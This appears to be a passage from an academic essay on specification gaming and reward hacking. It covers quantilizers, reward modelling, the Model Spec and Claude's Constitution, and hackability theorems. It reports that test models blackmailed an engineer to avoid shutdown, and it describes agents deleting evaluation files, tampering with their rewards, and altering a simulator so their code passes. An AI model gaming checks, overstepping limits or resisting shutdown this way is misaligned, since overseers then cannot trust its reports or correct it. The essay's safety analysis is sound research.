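Designers can also be wrong about where the boundary of a search space is. Sims meant his creatures to move under the laws of physics, but the search space included the errors in his collision code. The people who ran GenProg thought of it as editing a faulty program, but it could also delete the files used to judge the result. Both searches stayed within the rules of their spaces, which were larger than the designers had in mind.

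Changing the rules also doesn't require creativity in the demanding sense. Kelly's composing machine modifies its own rules, yet he considers it uncreative. Some agents can write new software tools for themselves, and Franceschelli and Musolesi think these tools fill gaps in an existing space rather than transform it. But such a tool may still let the agent take an action that its developers had not listed.

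The objection is partly right. If designers can make every available action harmless in every combination, search is safe however odd its results, and they should use such limits when they can. The limits would also hold against a creative machine that had to act through the same channels. Someone as original as Schoenberg who could only place stones on a board would affect nothing beyond it, except perhaps the opponent. But a more creative system would be more likely to discover that a channel does more than its designers believed, so the same limits deserve less confidence when applied to it.

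The main difficulty with restrictions on an agent is that any strict enough to prevent harm also prevent some of the work its designers want done. A company that wants an agent to repair its servers has to let the agent change them, and some of the changes that can repair a server can also break it.

### What understanding the purpose would add

So far, none of the qualities machines are said to lack has turned out to be necessary for the danger. There is also reason to think that lacking one of them, an understanding of a task's purpose, makes the danger worse. A person asked to repair a sorting program would see at once that returning an empty list is useless, even if it passed every test. A system that understood the purpose of a task could likewise recognise a loophole as a failure and reject it.

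For this to work, the system must represent the purpose in some way, compare candidates with that representation, and use the comparison in making its choice. AlphaGo compared candidate moves, but only by their chances of winning. If its developers had wanted a gentle game to encourage a beginner, they could not have conveyed that through its input. The agents that Franceschelli and Musolesi describe are better placed, because they evaluate their own answers and receive their tasks in ordinary language.

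The earlier calculation for random draws gives an idea of how much protection such a check might offer. One candidate in 10,000 was a loophole, and a search with 100,000 draws returned one almost every time. Now suppose the system recognises and rejects 99% of loopholes. One candidate in a million is then an undetected loophole, and the chance of returning one after 100,000 draws is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

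This is a large improvement, but after a million draws the chance is back to 63%. If the system still picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes its check, a longer search is more likely to select a loophole that the check misses.

Understanding also has to influence the choice, and some recent language models have gone ahead with behaviour they recognised as unintended. Brainard's remark that preferences do not matter to an AI model concerns what the model cares about. For safety, it is enough that the designers' preferences change which solution the model selects, whether or not the model cares about them.

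Anyone who says that machines merely search, without understanding what people meant, cannot rely on this protection or on Hibbard's answer to the smiley-face example.

### Search without an objective

The argument so far has assumed that designers give the search an objective and that the objective is imperfect. Joel Lehman, who later led the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, and Kenneth Stanley developed a kind of search that has no such objective. Novelty search scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found. The usual measure is

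ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i),

the average distance from candidate x to its k nearest neighbours, μ_1 to μ_k, among current and earlier behaviours.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze, describing each robot's behaviour by where it ended up. If the novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours and k is 2, a robot that stops three and five metres from its nearest neighbours scores 4, wherever the exit is. A robot that stops almost on top of two earlier ones scores close to zero, even right beside the exit. In a maze with a dead end near the exit, a search that rewards closeness to the exit tends to get stuck in the dead end. With novelty search, robots that finish in the dead end score less as more of them stop there, so the search moves on. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved such a maze far more reliably than the search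 for closeness, although its score did not depend on where the exit was.

A search can produce surprises even when nobody has misstated its goal. In one case from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, researchers looked for many different ways for a six-legged robot to walk. Their method kept the fastest gait it found for each pattern of contact between feet and ground. They expected to find nothing for the pattern in which no foot touched the ground, but the search produced a robot that turned over and walked on its elbows. The researchers welcomed the result, and speed was a good measure of what they wanted.

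The same kind of search could do harm if it acted on real systems. Novelty search might, for example, try out the actions available on a company's network, with behaviour described by the state in which each attempt leaves the servers. Deleting a database would score well the first time, because no earlier attempt had produced that state. It would score lower once similar states were on record, so the search would be less likely to repeat it, whereas a maximiser would keep using a loophole that scored well. Even one deletion, though, might seriously harm the company.

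Novelty could itself be called an objective, in which case the designers should have asked for results that were both new and harmless. Lehman and Stanley distinguish novelty from an objective because it has no fixed target, and a behaviour's score depends on what the search has found before. Either way, the remedy would probably involve more than a better score. The company would have to run the search on a copy of the network or withhold permission to delete anything, and these measures are part of the specification only if it is defined broadly enough to include the environment.

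## The view that the problem lies in the specification and is easier to solve there

The specification reply holds that if machines only search, the fault lies in the specification and is therefore easier to fix. The account by Krakovna and colleagues is a good starting point for this reply. They would count moving a company's search onto a copy of its network as a change to the specification.

### Where Krakovna and colleagues place the fault

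Krakovna and colleagues separate designing learning algorithms from designing rewards. Someone who develops algorithms wants an agent that scores highly on any objective it is given, so they would see the flipped brick as a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to score. Someone who wants a stack of bricks also needs a reward that is high only when the bricks are stacked. For the Lego task, that meant requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

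This is why they can put the flip and move 37 on one spectrum. Where a surprise falls on it depends on how correct the specification is, and they know of no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad. Suppressing every surprise would lose the good ones too, so designers have to work on the objective.

They do not think this work is easy. A slight error in the specification may do no harm while the algorithm is too poor to find the intricate solution that exploits it, but a very good algorithm might find it. Researchers' skill at specifying tasks therefore has to keep up with their agents' skill at finding solutions, much as Wiener thought our understanding of machines had to keep up with their performance. In 2020 they judged specification gaming "far from solved" and expected it to become harder to prevent as systems improved.

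This view claims both that the problem lies in the specification and that it is easier to solve there. If "specification" covers rewards, tests, instructions and environment, the first claim is true almost by definition, since one of these must have allowed any harmful solution. But the second claim does not follow. An engineer can correct a reward formula in minutes, but nobody can correct everything a hospital's computer network allows that quickly. People can easily place the fault in the specification in this broad sense and then assume that fixing it is as simple as rewording a sentence.

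The claim about difficulty needs reasons of its own, and there are several good ones.

### People can read, test and revise a specification

A reward function is often a few lines of code that a colleague can check, and some mistakes in it have general remedies. In the video game Coast Runners, designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly and gave it extra rewards for hitting green blocks along the track. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, the boat went round in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. They note that extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, a designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as progress along the track, and pays

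γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a boat that gains 5 on the way out loses 5 on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing.

A mathematical result removes a whole class of errors, which is better than fixing the reward for one circling boat. But it guarantees only that the extra rewards leave the best policy for the original reward unchanged, so if the original reward is wrong, the best policy will still be wrong.

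### A search has no will to overcome

Nothing in a search resists a change to its objective. When Sims changed his scoring rule, the next creatures adapted to the new one. If machines only search, correcting them should be more like debugging than like negotiating with an opponent.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a related case in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Yudkowsky had compared AI training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but left them with a taste for ice cream. Pope answers that people acquire this taste because eating ice cream triggers reward circuits in the brain. His lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He also argues that training instils a tendency more easily when the data contain many examples of it, and that people have left many examples of behaviour that fits human values.

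Pope adds that he is not calling this easy, especially since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. His advice also works only for bad actions that the reward function marks as bad, and designers may reward an unforeseen bad action without noticing.

A system without a will can still change its own specification. Krakovna and colleagues note that any specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. They imagine a system that gives drivers directions and scores well when its users are satisfied. It could nudge people toward destinations that are easier to reach, changing the preferences it was supposed to serve. They call this reward tampering. The deleted answer files in the GenProg experiment showed that it needs no motive.

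### Simulation exposes loopholes before deployment

Designers can run a search in a simulator, see what it exploits and correct the objective before mistakes have real consequences. A powerful search helps because it finds mistakes that someone reading the specification would miss. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that designers sometimes value this kind of creativity and use it to fix errors in a reward function or a physics model.

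Testing can also set an upper limit on the remaining risk. If n independent runs produce no loophole, designers can be 95% confident that the rate of loopholes per run is below about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a loophole, that limit is about one in 1,000. It applies only to the search and environment they tested, and a longer search or a larger network may have a different rate.

The simulator also has to contain the loophole for a simulation to reveal it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system whose designers wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security vulnerabilities. The designers may not be aware of this assumption, and a simulator built on it would leave the vulnerabilities out. Simulation is therefore most reassuring for closed tasks, such as board games, that a program can reproduce exactly.

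### Machines can learn objectives from human judgement

People can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. Reward modelling takes advantage of this. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r that predicts such choices, usually on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

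If A's score is higher by 2, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, and the agent then searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with about 900 comparisons and no written definition of a backflip. When an agent starts to exploit an error in the reward model, people can correct it with more comparisons. But the learned reward is still a proxy. In another of Christiano's experiments, described by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator wrongly thought the hand had grasped the object.

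The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a larger change, often called the assistance approach. The machine's task would be to satisfy people's preferences rather than a fixed objective. It would start out uncertain about those preferences and treat what people say and do as evidence of them. An order to make as many bottles as possible would be evidence that the factory owner wants bottles, but would not settle how many.

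Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it calculates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing him 20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the owner approves the plan only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Even if the plan has a 90% chance of being good, asking is worth 9 and going ahead only 7. In general, if U is the plan's value to the owner,

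E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The argument assumes that the owner judges the plan correctly, that asking has no drawbacks, and that the machine is still uncertain about the owner's preferences. Once the machine is sure of them, it has no incentive to ask, even if it is wrong.

People who hold the deflationary view can use reward modelling and assistance without crediting the machine with creativity, because a machine that maximises a learned score, or an expected value under uncertainty, is still searching for solutions that score well on an objective.

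### Designers can limit the search

Designers can also accept that the proxy is imperfect and optimise it less strongly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, developed a precise version of this approach called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designers choose a distribution γ over actions, for example by weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. The system ranks the actions by their proxy score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities in proportion to their weights under γ.

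With q = 0.01, the system never picks an action from the bottom 99%, and every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was under γ. In general, the probability of choosing an action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that an action does, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

If a person acting in the usual way would cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designers do not know what the disaster is or which action leads to it.

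In the earlier calculation, where one candidate in 10,000 was a loophole, a program that kept the best of 100,000 draws returned a loophole almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the same source of candidates would return a loophole 1% of the time, however many candidates it examined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it.

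Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy. The method also addresses an objection to systems that aim only for a good enough result. Such a system might build a maximiser to do the job, since the maximiser's result would be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if doing so is very improbable under γ.

### What the quantilizer assumes

The guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If ordinary human behaviour causes the harm once in 1,000 decisions, the same quantilizer may cause it once in ten. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Records of human work are a plausible source for routine jobs, but they contain nothing about jobs nobody has done.

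Staying close to human behaviour also excludes most good surprises. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times, so a quantilizer based on human moves, with q = 0.01, would have played it at most 1% of the time.

The guarantee covers a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a one in 10,000 risk per decision gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1% for the person. The risk can grow more when two separately quantilized choices are harmful only together, because each can become 100 times as likely, and the pair 10,000 times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

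A less obvious assumption is that whatever the proxy omits can only make things worse. Carey writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything it omits. If I is never positive and averages at least −k under human behaviour, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the expected loss from what the proxy omits is at most 10.

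This guarantee fails if the proxy also omits benefits. People's ordinary actions might do hidden harm and hidden good that roughly cancel out, so k is small, but the top-scoring actions might do the harm without the good. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the human behaviour has any guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three video-game tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy measured how far right it was. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an agent that maximised the proxy gamed it and did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better. At hopping, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than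 simple imitation of human players, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

### Other limits on the search

Engineers already use gentler forms of selection with language models. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers better odds, instead of always keeping the top-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* treats this as a way to choose any point between the model's usual output and full maximisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the scoring system, which reverses the exploration bonus that makes some agents seek unfamiliar situations.

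The gains so far are small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robots, with 75 candidate actions at each choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting was best on every measure, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

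*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues, however, that optimising less strongly sacrifices too much performance to be worthwhile, because it restricts a system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is sound. It considers myopic training more promising. This method never updates a system on outcomes beyond a short horizon and uses an overseer's approval to judge whether a step is good. A programming agent trained on final outcomes may learn to write easy tests for code it will write later. Under myopic training, passing those tests later does not reinforce the decision to make them easy. In experiments with language-model agents, this method prevented such multi-step reward hacking.

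This partly supports the reply, because it changes what training rewards and leaves the system free to search hard within each step. But it also makes the overseer's approval part of the specification, and an overseer can approve a step that turns out to be harmful.

### Specifications in ordinary language

By 2026 AI developers were writing much of their specifications for language models in plain prose. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions take priority when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Some rules are fixed, such as those against helping with catastrophic harm, but users can change defaults such as tone. Worked examples show how to apply the rules in difficult cases.

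The Model Spec tells a model acting for someone to weigh the side effects of each route to a goal, keep its actions proportionate, and prefer reversible ones. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this guidance covers harmful routes without naming them, so it also applies to unforeseen solutions.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It relies more on cultivating good judgement than on strict rules, but keeps some firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic argues that publishing the document lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. The two documents are good evidence that people can read and criticise a specification, and OpenAI has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback.

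OpenAI also considers whether a capable model could work out how to behave from just an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It answers that intelligence can replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but cannot determine which trade-offs people ought to make. It expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

### How well training on these documents works

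Developers have to turn a document into training examples and scores before it can affect a model, and their methods matter a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests with fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or done something similarly unethical to reach a goal.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in situations much like the tests reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and did better on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution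 and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These experiments are the best evidence here that a written specification can make the problem easier to solve, because the researchers varied the training and compared the results. They also found that training on situations like those in the tests reduced the misconduct the tests measured, but did not reduce misconduct on separate assessments. A developer who revises a specification by adding examples of each failure may therefore improve the model's test results more than its behavior in other situations.

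Compliance also seems to be improving between generations. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. In one, the developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three, so the model complies only if it writes one. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, was also the grader. The prompts were simple everyday requests that didn't try to trick the model or require it to act as an agent, so the results are little evidence about unforeseen routes to a goal.

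*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a harder test, in which an automated auditor tried to provoke violations over several turns of conversation. The test covered 205 testable statements from Anthropic's constitution and 197 from OpenAI's Model Spec. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differ in more than their training on the constitution, so that training may not explain the whole drop.

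Some of the remaining problems lie in the specification itself. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that Claude still occasionally used fabricated data, and that its rules sometimes conflicted, as when someone instructed it to lie. An editor can at least try to resolve a conflict between written rules.

OpenAI attributes its models' departures from the Model Spec to training, which is harder to change than the document. Training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec, may accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Better wording alone would not fix these four problems, because they arise in turning the document into a trained model.

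## How far a specification can be completed

People can read, test and revise a specification, so they can usually improve it. But the specification reply succeeds only if the specification becomes good enough for a strong search to maximise it without doing harm. Several theorems and a few experiments bear on how close designers can get to that standard.

### A demanding test for a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a system by its proxy could make it worse by the true reward, meaning the measure that fully captures what the designers want. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

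J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, so switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner when clean. A proxy that awards one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. Gaining a point on it means cleaning one more of those two rooms, which at least offsets the point the owner loses if the robot neglects the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic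 alone above cleaning both other rooms.

Rounding off the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. Skalse and colleagues conclude that leaving out details is safe here only if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

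### Why almost no proxy passes

This robot has only eight policies, because it either cleans a room or does not. If it could also clean a room with some probability, the two-room proxy, which was safe before, would fail. Cleaning only the attic, for certain, earns 1 by both measures. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 and the kitchen for certain earns 0.9 by the proxy but 1.9 by the true reward.

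Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation on it, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, contains an open set. The set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does too, so designers cannot avoid this result by considering only good policies.

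The reason is geometrical. The expected reward of a policy is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward therefore rises fastest in one fixed direction in the space of these counts. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even by one degree, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change.

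Finite sets of policies are an exception. For any true reward, Skalse and colleagues show that some other non-constant reward ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses the order of two policies, and stops where they tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition omitted from the original statement, that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the exception fails, because any two non-constant rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse.

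A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it can represent only finitely many policies. The exception may therefore cover real systems, but it is little help to designers because the proof starts from the true reward, and anyone who could write that down would not need a proxy.

The same 2026 paper extends the analysis to simulators, the tool proposed in the specification reply for finding loopholes. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality. This is nearly unavoidable on large sets of policies, and it can happen even on a finite set. But the paper also derives a planning horizon up to which any such reversal stays within a chosen tolerance, so a simulator may still be trustworthy for short tasks.

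### What the theorem leaves open

The hackability theorem does not prove that every imperfect proxy leads to bad results. Suppose each of three rooms is worth one point to the owner, and the proxy differs only in giving 1.01 points for the kitchen. These rewards are hackable, because cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.995 scores slightly more on the proxy than cleaning the attic for certain, but is worth slightly less to the owner. Yet a robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants.

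The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts harmless cases in which some policy would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In 2022 they also thought that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

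The theorem implies that designers cannot get a proxy nearly right and then rely on every further improvement in its score being harmless. Keeping the task narrow does not provide that assurance either, because a reward for cleaning is itself a proxy for everything the owner values, including the furniture, and the theorem applies to that reward and those values too. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting and then checking the policy before deployment. Otherwise, they say, designers have to restrict the policies or the optimisation, as quantilizers do, or stop relying on reward maximisation.

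### A definition based on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to what worries designers. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. It then looks at the policy π* that maximises the proxy, and calls the proxy hackable if

J₁(π*) < J₁(π_ref),

where J₁ is again the expected true reward and π_ref is the reference policy. A proxy that pays 1.01 for the kitchen is not hackable in this sense, because no reference policy can do better than cleaning every room.

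*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one and proves that, under certain conditions, a reward function repaired by its method is not hackable in the newer sense. Designers can therefore hope for guarantees about an imperfect proxy if they require only that optimising it does not leave people worse off than before.

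That requirement may be too weak. Suppose a system gains 20 points over the reference policy in each run but causes a loss of 10,000 points once in 1,000 runs. The losses average 10 points per run, so the system still does better than the reference policy on average, and its proxy does not count as hackable. But the average is a poor measure of safety if the loss is someone's death.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

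*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The objective includes only some of these attributes.

Suppose a system divides nine units among three goods, and the true value of the split is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃. Because of the square roots, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, so an equal split is best. If the system's objective leaves out the third good, the system moves units from that good to the other two.

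| Split | Proxy: first two goods | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.4, 4.4, 0.2 | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

By the end, the proxy has risen by 22% and the true value has fallen by 18%. Most of the damage comes late. The loss from taking the first unit of the third good is only 0.04, but the loss from taking the last fifth of a unit is 0.40.

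The incomplete objective can look like a success for a while. Starting from a split of 1, 1, 7, worth 4.65, the same optimisation raises the true value to 5.20 before lowering it to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern in a model of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only two of these into the objective. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Whichever two attributes the designers choose, people end up worse off than at the start.

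In the model, any optimisation that settles down drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. How much this matters depends on how low that level is and whether anything can make up for the loss. In the table, the third good cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 18%. If natural logarithms replace the square roots, the equal split is worth 3.30, a split that leaves the third good 0.001 units is worth −3.90, and the value falls without limit as the third good's share approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this kind of loss with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved.

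Two of the model's assumptions limit how widely this result applies. The omitted attribute has to compete for resources with the ones in the objective, and the system must always count more of the included attributes as an improvement. If 3.5 units of each included attribute satisfied the objective, two units would be left for the omitted one. A simulated robot stacking bricks takes nothing its designers need elsewhere, so the model gives no reason to expect a loss. A system that runs a company's servers or budget fits the assumptions much better.

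### Changing the objective during operation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for ways to avoid the loss, such as letting the objective refer to the whole state of the world, so that it can discourage changes to things it does not otherwise reward. Suppose the split starts at 5, 1, 3, and the system has to leave the third good as it found it. The system then does best by equalising the first two, which raises the true value from 4.97 to 5.20. The designers do not have to specify what the third good is worth, but the system must measure how much of it there is.

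The other remedy is to change the objective at regular intervals, based on the current situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, at least in theory, this produces value for people even under adversarial assumptions. In the example, someone who checks the split at 3.5, 3.5, 2 can see that the third good is running short and include it in the next objective. Moving half a unit from the second good to the third then raises the true value from 5.16 to 5.18.

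This result supports the specification reply by showing that an objective need not be complete at the start if people keep correcting it. But they must notice what is running short and act in time. If the system moves from 3.5, 3.5, 2 to 4.5, 4.5, 0 between two checks, almost all the damage is done before anyone can respond. Wiener's condition that correction must keep pace with the machine therefore still applies.

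### Close relatives of a forbidden solution

Designers often correct an objective by forbidding whatever went wrong. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a common result. Suppose a system ranks option X highest, and the designers add a penalty that they think excludes everything like X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty. Krcah had this problem when his second rule for jumping creatures still favoured tall ones.

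The forbidden option and its replacement tend to be similar because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the forbidden behaviour probably had a high value under the original reward. A penalty leaves that reward in place, so other options that score well for the same reason still do.

The simulated cars parked on a ramp because this kept the average speed of traffic high. If the designers forbade cars to stop, a car creeping along the ramp would have almost the same effect. If they then set a minimum speed, a car might drive up and down the ramp. These workarounds are hypothetical, but each would satisfy the new rule and defeat its purpose. Rewarding short journey times for every car would rule out parking and both workarounds, since none of them gets the car to its destination.

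### When patching converges

Patching can succeed. Suppose the harmful options that outscore the best intended solution fall into K groups, and each patch removes one group without creating another. After K patches, the intended solution has the highest score and the designers can stop. For the Lego robot, K was small, and each failure wasted only some time in a simulator.

The number of patches designers need depends heavily on how much each one excludes. If there are 10,000 groups, they need 10,000 patches when each removes one group, but only 14 when each removes half of the remaining groups. To write such broad patches, designers usually have to work out why an option scored well, as when they replace average speed with journey time.

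Patching may never be finished if the system keeps gaining new abilities, because these may add harmful options faster than designers can remove them. It also fails if nobody can tell that a solution is harmful, because the designers then don't know what to patch. And if a single failure would be catastrophic, designers can't rely on a process that needs 14 failures to make the objective sound.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that designers can typically patch an objective to exclude a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety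 threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Any engineer who thought of these steps could forbid them, but engineers might not think of them until after the grid had suffered a catastrophic blackout.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues also tried to measure how much designers would have to tell a very capable system to make its objective safe. They prove, under assumptions described below, that the objective must contain at least

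(1/p) · D(v, ε)

bits of information about what people want. Here v is the lowest average value that people would find acceptable, on a scale where the best possible outcome is 1. The number ε is roughly the value people could expect if the system maximised an arbitrary objective, and should be close to zero. D measures how far apart v and ε are:

D(v, ε) = v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε)).

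Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the system might be in, and p is that chance for the easiest outcome. A safe outcome is no use if the system cannot reach it, so the objective has to identify enough safe outcomes, about 1/p, that at least one is likely to be within reach.

With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person who says which of two answers is better conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million such judgements. That would be expensive, though a large company could probably afford it. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers. Specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, they say, and the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes to choose from. The theorem does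 not establish these estimates, but its practical importance depends heavily on them.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so learning that one blackout is bad would not help the system judge a slightly different one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the bound may stay just as high, but they assume that every outcome in a group is equally attainable and that a group is no easier to reach than its members. This is doubtful for broad groups. Many grid operators could manage a week without a blackout, but none could deliberately bring about one exact sequence of events. A system that generalised well from human judgements might therefore need much less information than the theorem suggests.

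The theorem applies only to fixed objectives that judge outcomes, not to those that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. More encouragingly, the paper also shows that, for outcome-based objectives, however little information the designers provide, optimising some objective to a limited degree does better than the best policy chosen with no information, provided such policies are not all equally good. In this model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from great competence at pursuing an incomplete objective.

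### Over-optimising a learned reward

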